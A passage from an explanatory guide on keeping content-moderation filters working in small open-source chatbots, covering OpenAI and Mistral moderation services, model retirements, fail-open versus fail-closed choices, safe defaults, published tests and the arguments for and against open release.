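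It is less clear whether a project may use the service with a model that doesn't come from OpenAI. When OpenAI introduced the service, it offered free checks for content from its own models and didn't support "monitoring of third-party traffic", according to its *New and improved content moderation tooling*. In the thread *Is the moderation API available for non OpenAI related content?*, a forum user later quoted OpenAI's support team as saying that content from any source is allowed. But someone replied in another thread, *Moderation API always returns 429*, that the service is intended for text that developers run through OpenAI's own API.

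OpenAI's current guide lets developers submit standalone text and doesn't specify where the text must come from. Output from a local model is probably allowed, but an operator who depends on this should ask OpenAI for a written answer.

OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service, and warns developers that rules based on its scores may need recalibration. Unlike Perspective, the service lets programs request a dated version by name, so an upgrade doesn't have to change a filter immediately. But OpenAI can still withdraw a dated version. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company announced on 28 April 2025 that it would retire its older text-moderation models, and shut them down on 27 October.

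Six months wasn't long enough for every volunteer project to update. On 4 December, 38 days after the shutdown, a contributor posted a patch that moves the OpenAI add-on for Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, to the newer moderation model (Drupal, 2025). The patch is only 439 bytes long, but somebody had to notice the problem, write the fix and share it, and each site then had to install it.

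As of 18 November 2026, OpenAI's published retirement list did not include the newer model. The company normally promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models.

### When the filter doesn't answer

If a content check fails to run, the chatbot can either block the message, which engineers call failing closed, or let it through, which they call failing open. Programmers sometimes make this choice without noticing. If the code blocks a message only when the filtering service returns the word "flagged", an error will count as a pass.

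On 6 June 2025, OpenAI's moderation model returned an unusual number of errors for 90 minutes, according to the company's status page. The hypothetical chatbot would receive about 625 messages in that time, 6 of them harmful. If every check failed, the two choices would compare like this with the hypothetical filter from earlier:

| | Harmful messages that pass | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
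| Filter working | 1 | 31 |
| Failing open | 6 | 0 |
| Failing closed | 0 | 619 |

For a general chatbot, failing open seems better here. It lets through about five more harmful messages than usual, while failing closed blocks harmless messages from more than 600 people. Failing closed might still be reasonable for a chatbot for young children.

Unlike a short interruption, a missing file or an expired password disables the filter until somebody fixes the problem. If the chatbot keeps answering without its filter for 30 days, 3,000 harmful messages go unchecked while the page looks normal, whereas users complain within the hour if it stops answering. A program should therefore refuse to start when its filter doesn't load, even if it tolerates a short interruption later.

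Faults like these can come from an account's settings as well as from a broken server. The developer who started the thread about error 429 found that OpenAI's service rejected even a single "hello" with a "too many requests" error, although the account's settings allowed 250 requests a minute.

Software differs in how it handles a failed moderation check. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* describes a "block_on_error" setting that blocks the user's message if Mistral's moderation service fails. OpenAI can return moderation scores together with a model's reply, but if the check fails, the reply may arrive with an error in place of the scores, so the developer's code has to check for that error before displaying anything. Later copies of FastChat try OpenAI's service up to three times and, if every attempt fails, treat the message as flagged.

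A small project can also keep a word list on its own computer for when the usual filter isn't working. The list would catch far less than the filter, but it would still stop the few terms the operator never wants to see. If the chatbot closes, it should explain that the safety check isn't working, so that users don't think they have broken a rule. The link to a crisis line should stay on the page, since the person locked out might need it.

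### What a publisher can still do

Developers can't make people who copy their code keep its safeguards, but they can make keeping them easier than removing them. Someone who copies a project probably changes whatever stops it from running and leaves the rest alone, so a filter that is on by default has a good chance of staying in place if it works straight after the download. A word list or a small classifier can do that, but a filter that calls OpenAI won't work until each new operator sets up an account.

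The AI disclosure should be on by default too, which may also help Ana in any dispute over who was responsible for it. Ben should have to change a clearly named setting to switch off either safeguard, and the program can print a warning each time it starts without the filter.

Ana should also specify exact versions of the filter and the model. Mistral and OpenAI both put dates in the names of moderation models, such as Mistral's "mistral-moderation-2603". Downloaded weights are safer, because no company can change or withdraw a file on Ben's disk, but they won't be updated for new slang. Hartmann and colleagues accept that Perspective needed retraining for this reason, but object to Jigsaw doing it without announcing it. Ana can update the filter when she chooses, run her tests on the new version and publish what changed.

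Those tests are more useful if she publishes them with the code. For Mara, they could check that:

- a set of harmless sentences passes the filter and a set of harmful ones doesn't
- every new user sees the AI disclosure before the first reply
- "Are you a robot?" gets the fixed answer, whatever the persona
- the chatbot does what the instructions promise when the network is disconnected

Ben can delete the tests as easily as the filter. The tests are meant to catch the more common case, in which he renames Mara or swaps the model and accidentally breaks the notice.

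He also needs to know how far to trust the filter. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) is a partial example of how to document this. OpenAI states that its tests date from September 2024 and don't cover more recent datasets or models. It also scores each category separately, using a measure that summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. Sexual content scores 0.950 and threatening harassment only 0.637, so the filter's weak points are easy to find. But the document doesn't include figures for the better accuracy OpenAI reports in forty languages, or a false-positive rate at any threshold.

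A small project can be more direct. With invented numbers, Ana's statement might read:

> We tested this filter on 3 November 2026 with 400 English messages written by adult volunteers. It caught 78 of 100 harmful messages and wrongly flagged 12 of 300 harmless ones. We have not tested it in other languages, with children, or on conversations of more than ten messages.

A teacher in Warsaw would see at once that these results don't apply to a Polish homework helper.

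Ana could try to require the safeguards in her licence, but she would have to find the copies that broke it and act against them. Few hobbyists have the time or money for that. The parts of a chatbot can also have different licences. The Vicuna Team put its code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence but offered the weights and the demo only for non-commercial use. Taori and colleagues banned commercial use of Alpaca, partly because LLaMA's licence and OpenAI's terms left them little choice. A project with such a ban doesn't meet the standard definition of open-source software, which doesn't allow limits on what people use the program for.

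### Does openness make a chatbot safer?

Perspective's retraining is the strongest evidence for openness in this section, because outsiders could detect it only by scoring old texts again. An operator who downloads a filter decides when it changes. François and colleagues argue that developers who control their safety tools face less risk from unexpected updates. Their report covers the Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 45 experts held in San Francisco in November 2024.

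Supporters of open release expect it to help with testing and local adaptation. Outsiders can examine a public model and calculate accuracy measures that require probability scores, which some closed services don't provide. People can also adapt a filter to their own language and community without waiting for a company. Perspective, a closed service, covered 18 languages, and volunteers couldn't add others.

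These are arguments about what openness allows, and participants at the meeting didn't measure how often those things happen. Mozilla and Columbia University organised the event as part of a series that began with an open letter calling openness "an antidote not a poison", and some participants worked for companies that publish open models. Even so, François and colleagues acknowledge large gaps, including a shortage of multilingual tests and too few ways for the communities most affected by AI harms to take part. They also report that safety tools often duplicate each other and don't work together, which makes them more expensive for small teams to use.

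The case against openness is that it takes away control. A company that finds a fault in its hosted chatbot can fix it for every user in an afternoon. Ana can fix Mara's code just as quickly, but Ben's users benefit only if Ben installs the update. Ana may not know that his copy exists, and she can't withdraw it if it is dangerous. Taori and colleagues accepted that publishing Alpaca's recipe would help some people build harmful models, but they published it because they thought the research it made possible outweighed this harm.

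François and colleagues borrow a similar argument from computer security, where specialists generally think that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, who can often get the tools anyway. The comparison fits small chatbots only in part. Someone who wants an unfiltered chatbot can already find the pieces elsewhere, so keeping Mara's code private would prevent little deliberate misuse. But a defender who installs a security tool is usually protecting their own system, whereas Ben decides whether to keep a filter that protects his users, who may never learn that he removed it.
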